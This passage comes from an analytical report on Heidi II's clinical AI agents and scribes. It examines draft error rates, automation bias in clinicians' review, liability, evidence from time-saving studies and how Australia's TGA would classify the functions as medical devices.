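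They found omissions in 18% of the drafts and hallucinations in 11.5%. In 9.3%, they found details from the visit that were wrong or did not belong. Most errors were mild or moderate, but 19 drafts (5.3%) had an error that the physician thought could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. One draft told a patient with ankle pain to start aspirin, which was not the plan.

The scribe's supplier also measured how much physicians edited 960 of the notes. Physicians changed 9% of the words in the median note and left 143 notes (14.9%) unedited. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% of words changed.

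A doctor may read a note and leave it unedited. In the assessment, 68% of the drafts received full marks, so many notes probably needed no correction. The median of 9% is also hard to interpret, because a small edit can matter more than a large one. Changing "10 mg" to "5 mg" alters one word and could prevent an overdose, while rewriting a whole paragraph may only make it sound more like the doctor.

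If serious errors had been as common in the 143 unedited notes as in the assessed drafts, about eight would have entered the record uncorrected. The real number may be lower, since physicians had more reason to leave good drafts unedited. Taylor did not compare the errors in the drafts with the final notes, so the pilot can't show how many errors physicians caught in review.

It also depends on physicians judging their own patients' notes, so any error a physician missed would not appear in the results. In Heidi's preprint, too, clinicians working unaided flagged fewer notes than an automated reviewer did (6.2% against 24.4%).

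Complaints from users are an even weaker measure of errors, because users often fix a mistake without reporting it. Heidi told the American Psychiatric Association in 2025 that hallucinations occurred in less than 1% of sessions, based on user feedback and reports from its own clinicians. The UC Davis physicians found them in more than 10% of drafts when asked to look for them, though the two figures may not describe the same software.

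Review also improves notes in ways that an error count may not capture. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared hedging, or words that express doubt such as "likely" and "possible", in two scribes' drafts and the final text of 62,811 note sections from University of California clinics. When clinicians replaced text, they added hedging to 4,803 sections that had none and removed it entirely from 3,135. The most common swap was from "likely" to "possibly".

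This kind of edit would matter in a referral, because a cardiologist may read "angina" as a settled diagnosis and "possible angina" as a question, and only the GP knows which she meant. But the study probably overstates the pattern. The clinicians' replacements were longer than the original text, which left more room for hedging words, and the researchers counted words such as "or" and "if" as hedges, though these often express no doubt.

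### Automation bias

People tend to accept a machine's output even when they know enough to see that it is wrong. Psychologists call this automation bias, and fluent drafts that are nearly always right are likely to encourage it.

In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) tested approval on work close to what Heidi's agents do. They asked 20 primary care doctors to answer simulated patient messages using AI drafts, and planted errors in four of the drafts. On average, the doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors, and they sent more than a third of the faulty drafts unedited. The study was small, and the doctors did not know the simulated patients, so they lacked one of their main advantages as reviewers. Still, they caught far fewer errors than the 90% or so that a clinic might hope for.

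Training, the safeguard that Heidi's Tim Cooper called for in Healthcare Today, may help less than its supporters expect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Doctors who received ChatGPT advice with errors planted in three of six cases scored about 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for those who received error-free advice. The study had no untrained group, so training may have reduced the effect of the errors, but it did not eliminate it.

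Heidi acknowledges automation bias in a blog post, where it says it limits outputs to what the source material supports and treats every output as a draft until a clinician approves it. The limit could reduce the number of errors that reach the clinician. The approval step is a less convincing remedy, because automation bias makes people worse at catching errors when they approve outputs.

### How much checking would 10 million tasks need?

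If agents did all 10 million tasks that Heidi surfaces each week and someone spent 15 seconds approving each result, the checking would take about 41,700 hours a week, the full-time work of more than 1,000 people. A doctor with 25 patients and 90 tasks a day would spend about 22 minutes a day on it.

Fifteen seconds is enough to read about 60 words. That covers a short reminder but not a full referral letter, and it leaves no time to open the chart and check the text against it.

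If 1% of the tasks were wrong, there would be 100,000 errors a week. Reviewers who caught 90% of them would let 10,000 through. The table shows how these numbers change under other assumptions, including a catch rate of one-third, roughly what the doctors achieved in the test by Biro and colleagues.

| Share of tasks that are wrong | Errors let through if reviewers catch 90% | If they catch half | If they catch one-third |
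|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 a week | 50,000 a week | 67,000 a week |
| 5% | 50,000 a week | 250,000 a week | 333,000 a week |

If 1% of the agents' results were wrong, the doctor with 90 tasks a day would get four or five wrong results in a working week. If 90% of those were caught at approval, about one would get through every two weeks. If a third were caught, about three would get through every week. These figures are illustrations, not estimates for Heidi II, whose agents' real error rate is not public. Many of the errors would be trivial.

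Making the agent more accurate would take no extra clinician time, unlike checking its work for longer. Halving the error rate would halve the number of errors that get through, as long as reviewers stayed equally alert. Doubling the review time to 30 seconds per task would add another 41,700 hours a week, and reviewers might not use the extra seconds to look for mistakes.

But the assumption about alertness is doubtful. A doctor who has approved 200 correct drafts in a row has little reason to expect an error in the next one, so the few remaining errors may be the hardest to catch. If a tool makes many errors, the doctor stays alert, but checking every word could take longer than doing the task by hand.

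### Where a clinician's review helps most

Even so, there is a good case for review, because a clinician who was in the room knows what the patient meant and may remember facts that nobody recorded. She can see that a technically correct recall notice would upset a family whose child has just died. Software that checks a draft against the record can't detect this problem until someone updates the record.

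Staff working without AI already forget recalls, attach the wrong result and send letters to old addresses. Even if reviewers miss some of an agent's errors, the agent could still be safer than an overworked office, but proving that would require error rates for both, and Heidi has published neither.

Review is much weaker as the only safeguard. Reviewers can't see from the agent's work that a patient was left out, they catch fewer errors as their workload grows, and they may catch few of the errors that look plausible. A clinic that wants to save time also has a reason to approve quickly, because careful checking uses up some of the time the agent saves.

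*From digital servitude to AI residents* (Zhai, 2026) proposes giving agents only low-risk work that follows a protocol, with links from each result to its source. Clinicians would supervise the agent without approving every step, and the software would slow them down at high-risk points. Under such a scheme, an agent preparing for a morning clinic could open charts without approval, while a standard reminder might need a single click. If a referral letter contained a new diagnosis or a drug dose, the clinician would have to check that item against the transcript before the letter was sent.

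This opinion piece addresses the load problem, but it is not a trial. If only one task in ten needed a careful look and each look took a minute, the doctor with 90 tasks would spend nine minutes reviewing instead of 22 minutes glancing at everything. The scheme depends on sorting tasks correctly, because a dangerous letter that the software classed as routine would get very little attention.

The information shown on the approval screen also matters. STAT's *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* warns that when AI hands work over to people, too little information can cause clinicians to overlook a patient who needs help, while too much can bury important details or lead to unnecessary tests. The article calls for controlled studies of how clinicians behave and for larger trials in real care. For Heidi II, a controlled study could compare a plain "Approve" button with a screen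 that highlights every drug, dose and date.

A practice could run a small version itself. With the clinicians' agreement, a manager could plant a few known errors in drafts for fictional patients and count how many the clinicians catch. The practice could also track how often people approve drafts unchanged and how long they take to review them. Taylor recommends tracking the share of unedited notes because a rise could be an early sign that physicians are reading less carefully.

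### Who is liable for an approved error?

Heidi says that final responsibility rests with the reviewing clinician, and writes on another page that clinicians "remain fully responsible". These statements by the supplier do not determine how a court would rule if a patient were harmed.

Ahpra, the agency that registers health practitioners in Australia, also says in its AI guidance that practitioners remain responsible for safe care whatever technology they use, and must apply their own judgement to its output. A GP who signs an agent's referral with the wrong dose is therefore unlikely to avoid responsibility by blaming the agent.

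But she may not be the only one liable. In a negligence case, a court generally asks whether each party took reasonable care. An employer is usually liable for its employees' negligence at work, and a practice could also be directly at fault if it turned approvals off or gave staff no time to read the drafts. Heidi could face a claim if a software defect contributed to the harm. Its contract with the practice may limit what the practice can recover, but the patient is not a party to that contract.

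The rules also differ among the five countries where Heidi sells its agents. In New Zealand, a public no-fault scheme covers injuries caused by treatment, and patients generally can't sue for compensation if it covers their injury. They can still complain to the Health and Disability Commissioner, who may find that the doctor or the practice failed to meet the required standard.

Heidi's formula is hardest to apply to a Routine that acts without approval. If a practice administrator saved the job and the agent sends a wrong message at 6 a.m., no clinician has reviewed it. The most obvious target for a claim would be the practice that chose the settings, followed by Heidi if it allowed an unsafe setting. No court seems to have ruled on such a case yet. Before letting a Routine run unchecked, a practice would do well to ask its insurer whether the policy covers the agent's actions, and to record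 who chose the settings and why.

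## Does the software save clinicians time, and whose work does it change?

In its press release for Heidi II, Heidi says the average doctor spends 8.7 hours a week on administrative work, about a sixth of their working time. Heidi presents this as a problem for health systems "globally", but the study it links to covers only the United States. Steffie Woolhandler and David Himmelstein published the study in 2014 using a 2008 survey of 4,720 doctors, so the data were 18 years old when Heidi launched its agents.

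Most of the 8.7 hours also go to work that Heidi's agents were not built for. CUNY SPH's *Paperwork consumes one-sixth of US physicians' time and erodes morale* (2014), a summary from the researchers' university, explains that the figure covers billing, insurance approvals, contracts, and managing money and staff. The figure excludes writing notes, contacting other doctors and ordering tests, which the researchers counted as patient care. It would exclude referrals and chart preparation, two of Heidi's main examples, for the same reason. The insurance check through Availity is one of the few Heidi examples it would include.

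The study also found that doctors with fully electronic records spent more of their time on administration (17.2%) than doctors with paper records (15.5%). The software may not be the cause, because doctors in very large groups did more administration, and those groups may have gone electronic earlier.

Newer figures would have supported Heidi's case better. In an article about the company, SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that practitioners in 2024 spent 27.2 hours a week on direct patient care, 13 hours on indirect care such as orders and documentation, and 7.3 hours on administration. The 13 hours of indirect care are much closer to the work Heidi's software does.

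### What controlled studies of scribes found

The best evidence on time comes from studies of AI scribes. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Paul Lukac and colleagues at UCLA randomly assigned 238 doctors to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot scribe, use the Nabla scribe, or write notes as usual. The trial lasted two months and covered about 72,000 visits.

Doctors with Nabla cut their average time per note from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. But the control group also got faster, from 4 minutes 22 seconds to 4 minutes 4 seconds, so Nabla saved about 23 seconds per note compared with the control group. Lukac and colleagues put the saving at 9.5%, with a 95% confidence interval (a range of plausible values) from 1.8% to 17.2%. For DAX, they estimated a saving of 1.7%, but the interval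 ran from a 9.4% saving to a 5.9% increase in time, so the trial doesn't show whether DAX saved any time.

Doctors used the scribes in only about a third of their visits, and the averages include the visits where they didn't. If Nabla's whole effect came from the 29.5% of visits where doctors used it, it saved about 78 seconds per visit. At that rate, using it in every visit would save about half an hour over a day of 25 visits, but doctors probably chose the visits where they expected the scribe to help most.

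A larger study, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* by Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, appeared in the medical journal JAMA in April 2026. It compared 1,809 clinicians who got a scribe with 6,772 who did not, at five American academic health systems. Per eight hours of scheduled patients, roughly a full clinic day, clinicians with a scribe spent 13.4 fewer minutes in the EHR (interval 9.1 to 17.7) and 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation (13.7 to 18.3). They also had about half an extra visit a week (0.17 to 0.81).

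Clinicians at four of the five sites chose whether to have a scribe. The researchers compared changes over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences between clinicians with and without a scribe. But if some clinicians signed up just as they were reorganising their work, the scribe's estimated effect would also include the effect of that reorganisation.

Among clinicians who got a scribe, average time in the EHR fell by about 35 minutes after scribes arrived at their health system. In a simple before-and-after comparison, the scribe would appear to have saved all 35 minutes, but the adjusted estimate, which took the control group into account, was 13. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes* describes a similar case among 3,442 physicians. Time per note fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes for scribe users, but also from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes for everyone else.

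Savings were larger in primary care, at about 25 minutes in the EHR, which Rotenstein told TechTarget is "actually a big deal". Clinicians who used the scribe in at least half their visits also saved more, at 27 minutes of documentation, but only about a third of those with a scribe used it that much. In *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology*, one doctor reported saving 15 minutes a day, while another called the tool "far less time-saving than I had anticipated".

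Two other studies also found modest savings. UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* reports that AI scribes reduced burnout and documentation time in a randomised trial in Wisconsin. The saving was 0.36 hours (about 22 minutes) a day, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. For *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan, Rafi and colleagues, 2026), observers in Singapore sat in on 169 consultations and timed the work. Documentation took 4.5 minutes with a scribe and 5.3 without. None of the four studies tested Heidi.

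### Heidi's own figures

Heidi's claims are several times larger.

| Source | Basis of the comparison | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Nabla) | Randomly assigned control group | About 23 seconds a note |
| Tan and colleagues | The same clinicians without a scribe | 0.8 minutes a visit |
| Rotenstein and colleagues | Colleagues without a scribe | 16 minutes of documentation per eight scheduled hours |
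| Consultant360 (Wisconsin) | Randomised trial | About 22 minutes a day |
| Heidi, Canada | Clinicians' own estimates | 13 minutes a visit |
| Heidi, Australia | Heidi's usage data and outside evaluations | 59 minutes a day |

The Australian figure comes from Heidi's 2025 impact report. MacKenzie (2026), in *Unlocking capacity for care*, attributes the report's findings to "aggregate platform data and independent evaluations" but doesn't explain how Heidi calculated the minutes. Usage data can show how long a clinician spent editing a draft, but somebody has to estimate how long the same note would have taken without Heidi.

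Metro South Health, a public health service in Queensland that uses Heidi, also reports a saving of 59 minutes a day but does not say how it measured this. Because the figures are identical, one organisation probably took the number from the other, or both took it from the same source, so it is not a second confirmation. In Metro South's trial, 92% of clinicians said they spent less time on administration, but only 22% said the scribe improved their wellbeing at work.

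More information is public about the Canadian figure. CanHealth's *Heidi AI scribes save 13 minutes per visit* (2026) covers five Ontario pilots with 333 clinicians and 111,770 visits, and states that the time savings are self-reported. Thirteen minutes is about three times as long as the UCLA doctors spent on a whole note before they had a scribe. Some of the Canadian visits were hour-long mental health appointments with long notes, and clinicians may have included letters in their estimates. Clinicians estimating from memory may also think of their worst notes first.

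The pilots saved 25,098 hours in total by this measure, but Heidi gives 225,098 hours on its impact page. The smaller number must be right, because Heidi values the time at $2.51 million, assuming $100 an hour.

On the same page, Heidi reports 72.2 million "hours supported" worldwide over 187.7 million patient interactions. That averages 23 minutes per interaction, longer than many GP appointments. Heidi doesn't define "supported" there, and the total may include time the software spent listening to visits. Heidi also labels the Australian figure "59 minutes of support" on that page, whereas MacKenzie describes it as capacity released. If "support" means the same thing in both figures, the 59 minutes may not all be time saved.

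Heidi's figures from single customers vary widely. Heidi says documentation at a mental health clinic in Ottawa fell from 213 to 71 minutes a week. Over a five-day week, 213 minutes is about 43 minutes a day, so these clinicians could not have saved 59 minutes a day. *Heidi report says AI tool cuts NHS paperwork by 86%* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports Heidi's claim that documentation time in Britain fell by an average of 86%. For GPs at one large group, Modality Partnership, Heidi claims a cut of 51%. Rotenstein and colleagues found a cut of about 10%.

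Heidi may still save more time than the scribes in the controlled studies. Many of its users are GPs, and people who pay for their own subscription probably use it often. But even the heavy users in the JAMA study saved less than half the time Heidi claims for its average Australian user.

### What could agents add?

There is more time to save outside the note. Clinicians with a scribe in the JAMA study still spent about 6.8 hours in the EHR for every eight hours of scheduled patients. Documentation took 2.6 of those hours, and the other 4.2 went to tasks such as reviewing charts, answering messages and dealing with test results. Agents could help with some of this, but much of it is reading and deciding, which the clinician still has to do.

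The time an agent saves is the time the task used to take, minus the time to instruct the agent, review its work and correct it. Suppose a doctor has 20 patients tomorrow and normally spends three minutes preparing each chart. The reading time in the table comes from Raymond Brown's testimonial in Heidi's release, and the other numbers are assumptions.

| Step | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Preparing 20 charts by hand | 60 |
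| Instructing the agent | 2 |
| Reading 20 summaries, 30 seconds each | 10 |
| Checking key facts against the record, 30 seconds each | 10 |
| Correcting three summaries, four minutes each | 12 |
| **Time saved (60 − 34)** | **26** |

If the doctor skipped the checks, she would save 48 minutes, but three patients would have wrong summaries. If she used to spend only one minute on each chart, the agent would add 14 minutes to her work. Agents therefore save the most time on tasks that are slow to do but quick to check. Many of the 10 million tasks that Heidi surfaces each week are probably too small for agents to save much time on them.

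There seems to be no public measurement of the time Heidi II saves, and no controlled study that timed clinicians using a similar agent. CanHealth notes that in the Canadian report from July, Heidi left coverage of its agents to "future reporting".

A practice could run its own test by timing one job, such as chart preparation, for two weeks and then giving the agent to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. The other half would show how much the work changed for other reasons. Clinicians with the agent would have to count time spent checking and correcting its work, and staff should log any errors found later.

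### Nurses, receptionists and medical secretaries

Figures for doctors miss most of the administrative work in a clinic. *Administrative burden on U.S. physicians*, published by PNHP, a group that campaigns for public health insurance in the US, quotes a study by Woolhandler and Himmelstein on the time practices spent dealing with insurers. The figures come from surveys in 2006 and are in hours per week per doctor in the practice.

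| Who did the work | United States | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Nurses | 20.6 | 2.5 |
| Clerical staff | 53.1 | 15.9 |
| Senior administrators | 3.1 | 0.5 |

American doctors did only about 4% of this work themselves. The surveys are old, and insurers now handle more of the work online, but an agent that checks insurance would still mostly save time for clerical staff. It would save much less time in Canada, where Heidi also sells its agents.

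An agent can also move work from one person to another. If a receptionist used to prepare the recall list and a doctor now has to approve the agent's version, the practice may save an hour of the receptionist's time and lose ten minutes of the doctor's. That could still be worthwhile, but it takes up doctors' time, which Heidi promises to save.

Medical secretaries' work began to change with the scribe. Sanjay Ranchod, a surgeon in Cape Town, says in a testimonial published by Heidi that he no longer dictates and his staff no longer type, which has spared them carpal tunnel syndrome. They now edit the letters the software drafts. Heidi claims that letters in Britain that used to take nine days now take two and a half minutes. Patients and their GPs benefit most from this, because a letter spends most of the nine days waiting in a queue. The secretary saves only the few minutes it took to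 type.

The controlled studies measured clinicians' time, and none reports what happened to support staff. In its savings calculator, Heidi presents saved hours to managers as staff and money. The default example assumes that each provider saves ten hours a week, and converts the total into 175 full-time providers, worth US$14.5 million a year. An employer gets that money only if it employs fewer people or brings in more paying patients. Saving a few minutes between appointments doesn't eliminate a doctor's post, but most of a secretary's job may disappear at once if it consists mainly of typing letters.

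Agents will also create new work for staff, who will have to set up the Routines, keep the patient list clean and handle the cases an agent couldn't finish. If a sweep finds 40 children overdue for vaccines, the children benefit, but a nurse has to give the vaccines.

### Rest, longer visits or more patients?

Heidi says it aims to "double the world's capacity for care". In the JAMA study, scribes raised the number of visits by 1.7% relative to clinicians without one. Before adjustment, visits fell in both groups, by about 1.5 a week for clinicians with a scribe and 1.8 for the others. Primary care clinicians saved more time than specialists but showed no clear increase in visits (0.18 a week, interval −0.47 to 0.83).

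It is unclear whether the saved time gave clinicians more rest. Work outside scheduled hours fell by 3.1 minutes per eight scheduled hours, but the interval around that estimate includes no change. Some alternative analyses did find a significant drop. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have spent part of the saved time on messages, test results and checking notes, but they did not measure this.

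In Singapore, clinicians seem to have used the time to pay more attention to patients. Tan and colleagues found no clear change in the total time per patient, but clinicians looked at the patient for 77% of the consultation, up from 70%. The study had only nine clinicians, all experienced users who chose which sessions to have observed. Two of Heidi's British customers report similar effects. In Healthcare Today's *Heidi saves our clinicians admin time* (2026), a psychiatrist credits the software with helping clinicians build rapport. In its *‘Game changing’ AI platform is transforming GPs’ working lives* (2026), a manager at a federation of GP practices says that doctors have more time for patients. Heidi II is not on sale in the UK, so neither account is evidence about the agents.

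Clinicians may also feel less burned out without saving much time. In the UCLA trial, burnout scores improved by about 7% with both scribes, even though DAX had no clear effect on time. Correcting a draft may be less tiring than writing a note from memory at the end of the day. But the doctors knew whether they had a scribe, which could have influenced their answers, and the researchers want larger trials to confirm the result.

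Doubling capacity would take far larger time savings than any of these studies found. According to 2024 figures from SiliconANGLE, practitioners spend 27.2 hours a week on direct care and 20.3 on indirect care and administration. If software eliminated all of the indirect care and administration, and practitioners spent every saved hour with patients, direct care would rise by 75%, to 47.5 hours. To double the number of patients, they would also have to shorten visits or let software handle some patients without them.

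Whoever controls the appointment schedule will largely decide whether clinicians keep the time they save. None of the health systems in the JAMA study required clinicians with a scribe to book more patients, and the estimated extra revenue was only US$167 per clinician a month. A practice paid per visit might choose to fill the saved time with appointments. An hour saved each day is enough for four more 15-minute appointments, from which Heidi would identify about 14 more tasks at its current rate.

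## Is a clinical agent a medical device, and what must patients be told?

Heidi calls its agents' work administrative, and that label has legal consequences. Software is a medical device if it is intended for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, monitoring or treatment, and the company that sells it must then have evidence that it is safe and works. Software that only does office work is not a medical device, so its maker can sell it without meeting those requirements.

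In Australia, Heidi's home market, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) regulates medical devices. A device must be on the TGA's Australian Register of Therapeutic Goods before a company may supply it there, unless an exemption applies. The TGA does not seem to have published a ruling on Heidi II, but its guidance on scribes is specific enough to try applying to the agents.

### The test is the intended purpose

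The TGA asks what the maker intends each function of a scribe to do. It looks beyond the maker's word to advertising, websites, instructions, technical documents and how a reasonable user would use the product. One platform can contain some functions that are medical devices and others that are not.

In one of the TGA's examples, a scribe only summarises visits, but its maker advertises it as a guide to diagnosis and treatment. The advertising makes it a medical device. In another, the maker describes the scribe as purely administrative and adds a disclaimer, but users can ask for "insights" that include possible diagnoses. That feature makes the scribe a medical device despite the disclaimer. The TGA expects developers to prevent foreseeable misuse through product design before relying on warnings.

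Whether software counts as a medical device doesn't depend on the kind of technology it uses, as Williams, Teague and colleagues (2026) of the law firm Clayton Utz point out in *Healthcare software*. It also doesn't depend on how often the software is wrong, so a scribe that regularly confuses drug names can stay outside the device rules if its only purpose is to write up the visit.

The TGA's guidance includes a table of common functions, shortened here.

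| Function | Administrative | Medical device |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing a patient's history | Presents or organises the complete information | Selects, ranks or analyses it to suggest a diagnosis or treatment |
| Drafting a referral letter | Passes on what the clinician said or wrote | Adds suggestions about diagnosis or treatment |
| Summarising a record | Organises it without judging what is clinically important | Selects or interprets it to suggest a diagnosis or treatment |
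| Medical coding | Assigns codes to what the clinician documented | Draws diagnostic conclusions from the codes |
| Reference information | Finds it without applying it to a particular patient | Applies it to one patient to suggest a diagnosis or treatment |
| Chatbot | Helps the user find and manage information | Produces clinical conclusions that the clinician had not reached |
| "Insights" | Summarises existing information | Produces diagnoses, tests, treatments or follow-up that the clinician had not identified |

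The second and third columns don't cover summaries that are incomplete but recommend nothing, such as one that omits half the record. Much of what Heidi's agents write is of this kind.

### An agent that orders tests

The TGA also describes an agent, in Example 8, that writes the note and saves it to the patient's record without a clinician's review. It then works out from the transcript which follow-up tests the patient needs and orders them without asking anyone. The TGA classes this agent as a medical device because it makes judgements and takes actions that would otherwise fall to a health professional.

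The agent in this example both chooses the test and acts without approval, so the example doesn't settle how an agent that does only one of these would be classified. The next table is an interpretation based on the rest of the guidance.

| | A clinician approves the order | Nobody approves the order |
|---|---|---|
| The clinician asked for the test during the visit | Probably administrative | Unclear |
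| The agent chose the test | Probably a device | A device (Example 8) |

The bottom left cell matters most for Heidi, which stresses that clinicians approve its agents' work. Approval makes an agent safer, but the TGA is likely to consider software that suggests investigations a medical device even when a doctor makes the final decision.

The top right cell could depend on a clinic's settings, since Heidi lets customers choose how much approval some jobs need. A clinic that turned approval off would not change what Heidi intended. But if Heidi designed the setting to be used that way and described it in its help pages, the TGA could treat that use as part of the intended purpose.

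### Heidi's announced uses under the test

**Drafting a referral** looks administrative in its basic form. A GP tells a patient that she will write to a cardiologist about his chest tightness, and the agent turns her note into a letter for her to check. In a similar example, the TGA allows the software to add information from the patient's record, as long as it does not decide what is relevant.

That condition is harder to meet than it sounds. If the GP's template asks for current medications and allergies, she has made the selection herself. If the agent picks three of the patient's twelve past problems because a cardiologist would want to know about them, it has judged relevance, and it is debatable whether the letter still meets the condition. The case would be weaker still if the letter called the symptom "suggestive of cardiac aetiology" when the GP had not said so. In slides for a talk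 in July 2026, the TGA's Gabrielle Harradine treated generating diagnoses that nobody stated in the visit as a medical device function (Harradine (2026), in *Software and AI compliance and reforms*). An occasional unstated diagnosis would probably count as a fault in an administrative product, but a feature that regularly offered them would be much harder to defend as administrative.

It is arguable whether **pre-charting** makes an agent a medical device. A list of medications and recent results, copied from the record with links to the source, is close to what the TGA lists as administrative. But one of Heidi's customers says a summary takes thirty seconds to read, and nobody can read a complete record in that time, so the agent has to leave things out. It could select by a fixed rule, such as including all results from the past six months. If it instead chooses the results that seem important,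 it is assessing clinical significance.

Heidi's example job also flags the morning's complex visits. The TGA says that a scribe which "prioritises, triages or monitors patients" is likely to be a medical device. Flagging a visit because the patient has booked a double appointment would be harmless office work, but flagging it because the patient's kidney function is falling is a clinical assessment.

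Whether **a panel sweep** makes the agent a medical device depends on who decided what each patient needs. In the immunisation example, the national schedule sets the dates and the practice's procedure sets the steps, so the agent mostly compares dates, which suggests the work is administrative. But preventing disease is one of the purposes that make a product a medical device in Australia, and no clinician had identified Ana as needing a second recall before the agent listed her. In the TGA's table, recommending follow-up that the clinician had not identified counts as a medical device function.

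A less precise instruction would make the agent more likely to count as a medical device. If a GP asks for "patients with diabetes who should have their kidneys checked", and the agent decides from each record who is at risk and how soon they need the test, it is recommending investigations.

**Cited research applied to a patient** comes closest to what the TGA considers a medical device. Software that tells a GP the usual dose of a drug is providing reference information, but if it uses a patient's age and kidney function to answer what dose suits him, it is applying that information to an individual.

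Heidi's marketing makes it harder to present Evidence as a library search. Heidi advertises "evidence during patient visits with live suggestions" on its paid plans and describes Evidence as a product for guidelines and decision support. It also scores Evidence's answers on how likely a clinician is to act on them and how badly that could harm a patient. This is a sensible safety test, but it shows that the company expects the answers to affect care. Heidi's statement that its software does not exercise clinical judgement would not settle whether Evidence is a medical device, because the TGA gives little weight to disclaimers.

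Under this reading, Heidi might have to register or withdraw one function while the rest of Heidi II stayed on sale. But the functions share a screen and a chat box. If users can type any request, Heidi has to either stop the administrative agent from answering clinical questions or accept that reasonable users will ask it clinical questions.

### From a review to enforcement

The TGA's concern about scribes predates Heidi II. In July 2025 it reported that some scribes proposed diagnoses or treatments and were "potentially being supplied in breach of the Act", according to The Medical Republic's *AI scribes come under TGA scrutiny*. The TGA then began reviewing the products on the market. Most scribes did not yet suggest diagnoses or treatments, according to Information Age's *TGA stepping up regulation of AI scribes in healthcare*.

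For the review, the TGA asked suppliers to describe their products' features in a voluntary form. According to TGA's *Digital Scribes*, the agency told suppliers in the form that if a product was likely to be a medical device, they might have to stop providing it or remove the features concerned. They could then apply to have the product registered with those features.

By August 2026, the TGA had finished a year of talks with companies. Tracey Duffy, head of its product quality division, told a Sydney conference that the review had "moved into compliance action" against suppliers whose scribes worked as medical devices without approval. The Medical Republic's *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns* (2026) reports that Duffy also criticised "scope creep", AI that influenced clinicians' decisions, and weak monitoring of products after release. Duffy said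 action could follow over the next 12 months.

The results were public by late October. The TGA had found about 100 scribe suppliers in Australia, and 40 answered its survey. It then looked closely at 12 of the most widely used products, including Heidi's, according to Information Age's *AI medical scribes could face Australian regulatory hurdle* (2026).

| The TGA's assessment | Products |
|---|---|
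| Includes functions likely to make it a medical device | 8 |
| Needs more information | 2 |
| Unlikely to be a medical device | 2 |

It is not public which group Heidi's product is in. A spokesperson told newsGP's *Little oversight* earlier in the year that the TGA does not comment on individual reviews. Eight of the 12 products are in the first group, so Heidi's could easily be one of them. The totals are a weak guide to the other suppliers, because the most popular scribes may also have the most features.

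Even a finding about Heidi would have limited bearing on Heidi II. The TGA finished its year of talks eight weeks before the agents launched, so its assessment probably covers only the scribe and perhaps Evidence. The TGA told suppliers they had to assess every new feature themselves, whatever the outcome of the review.

Yesil (2026), in *AI Scribes Facing Strict Medical Device Rules*, writes that none of the suppliers in the review had registered their software as a medical device. The article is a short blog post that cites no register search, so the claim needs confirmation. A practice can check by searching the register for the manufacturer's name.

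Yesil also warns that clinics using unapproved scribes face "significant regulatory liability". This probably overstates the risk from the TGA. The offence is supplying an unregistered device, and Harradine lists clinical practice among the things the TGA does not regulate. A clinic could still have trouble with its insurer or face a professional complaint, and it could lose at short notice a feature it relies on.

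The TGA's options against a supplier range from guidance and warning letters to infringement notices, civil penalties and criminal prosecution. Harradine writes that the TGA will start with voluntary compliance and escalate if necessary. It sets priorities partly by the severity of possible harm and the number of people affected, so Heidi's reach would make it a higher priority. The TGA does not seem to have taken any public action against the company.

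### The exemption for decision support

A scribe that counts as a medical device may not need to be on the register. Australia exempts some clinical decision support software, which helps health professionals decide about a patient's care. In TGA's *Understanding clinical decision support system software regulation*, the exemption has three conditions:

- The software's only purpose is to provide or support a recommendation to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
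- It does not directly analyse medical images or signals from another medical device, such as a heart monitor.
- It does not replace the health professional's judgement.

Exempt software is still a medical device. Its supplier does not have to apply for registration before supplying it, but must notify the TGA within 30 working days of first supplying it, meet the general safety requirements and report harm to patients.

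The third condition causes the dispute over AI. According to the TGA, a clinician can apply her own judgement only if she can see how the software reached its recommendation. A flowchart based on a published guideline passes, because she can follow each step. Under the TGA's guidance before November 2026, software that used AI to generate recommendations could not qualify.

For panel sweeps, this oddly meant that a fixed rule in an EHR that reminds a GP about overdue tests could qualify for the exemption, while a language model that produced the same list from the same records could not. The TGA's reason was that nobody can fully trace how the model reached its answer, whereas anyone can read the rule. But in both cases, a nurse checks the list against the dates in the record.

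A software supplier made a similar objection in The Medical Republic's *How the TGA can enable safe AI in healthcare*. The article argues that clinicians should be able to review the basis of a recommendation, and that this doesn't require explaining the model's internal logic. Citations make much of this review possible, because a doctor can open the guideline and compare it with what the software wrote. But that check is less adequate if the model also chose which of 40 guidelines to search, or left out a conflicting one without any indication. The supplier has a commercial interest in a wider exemption.

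The exemption changed on 1 November 2026, five weeks after Heidi II launched. The TGA says the purpose is "greater clarity about when the exemption applies" in a notice listed with its *Updated classification rules for certain combination products*. It also marked its older guidance as under review (TGA's *Understanding clinical decision support system software regulation*), so the flat exclusion of AI may change. Under the TGA's guidance on scribes, a scribe may be exempt if it only makes recommendations to health professionals, does not analyse information from another medical device, and shows how it generated each recommendation.

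Heidi's agents could still fail the first condition, because an agent that recommends a test and then drafts and sends the request is doing more than recommending. Suppliers who rely on the exemption should also expect questions, because Harradine's slides list a systematic review of software that companies have notified as exempt.

### The UK, the EU and the United States

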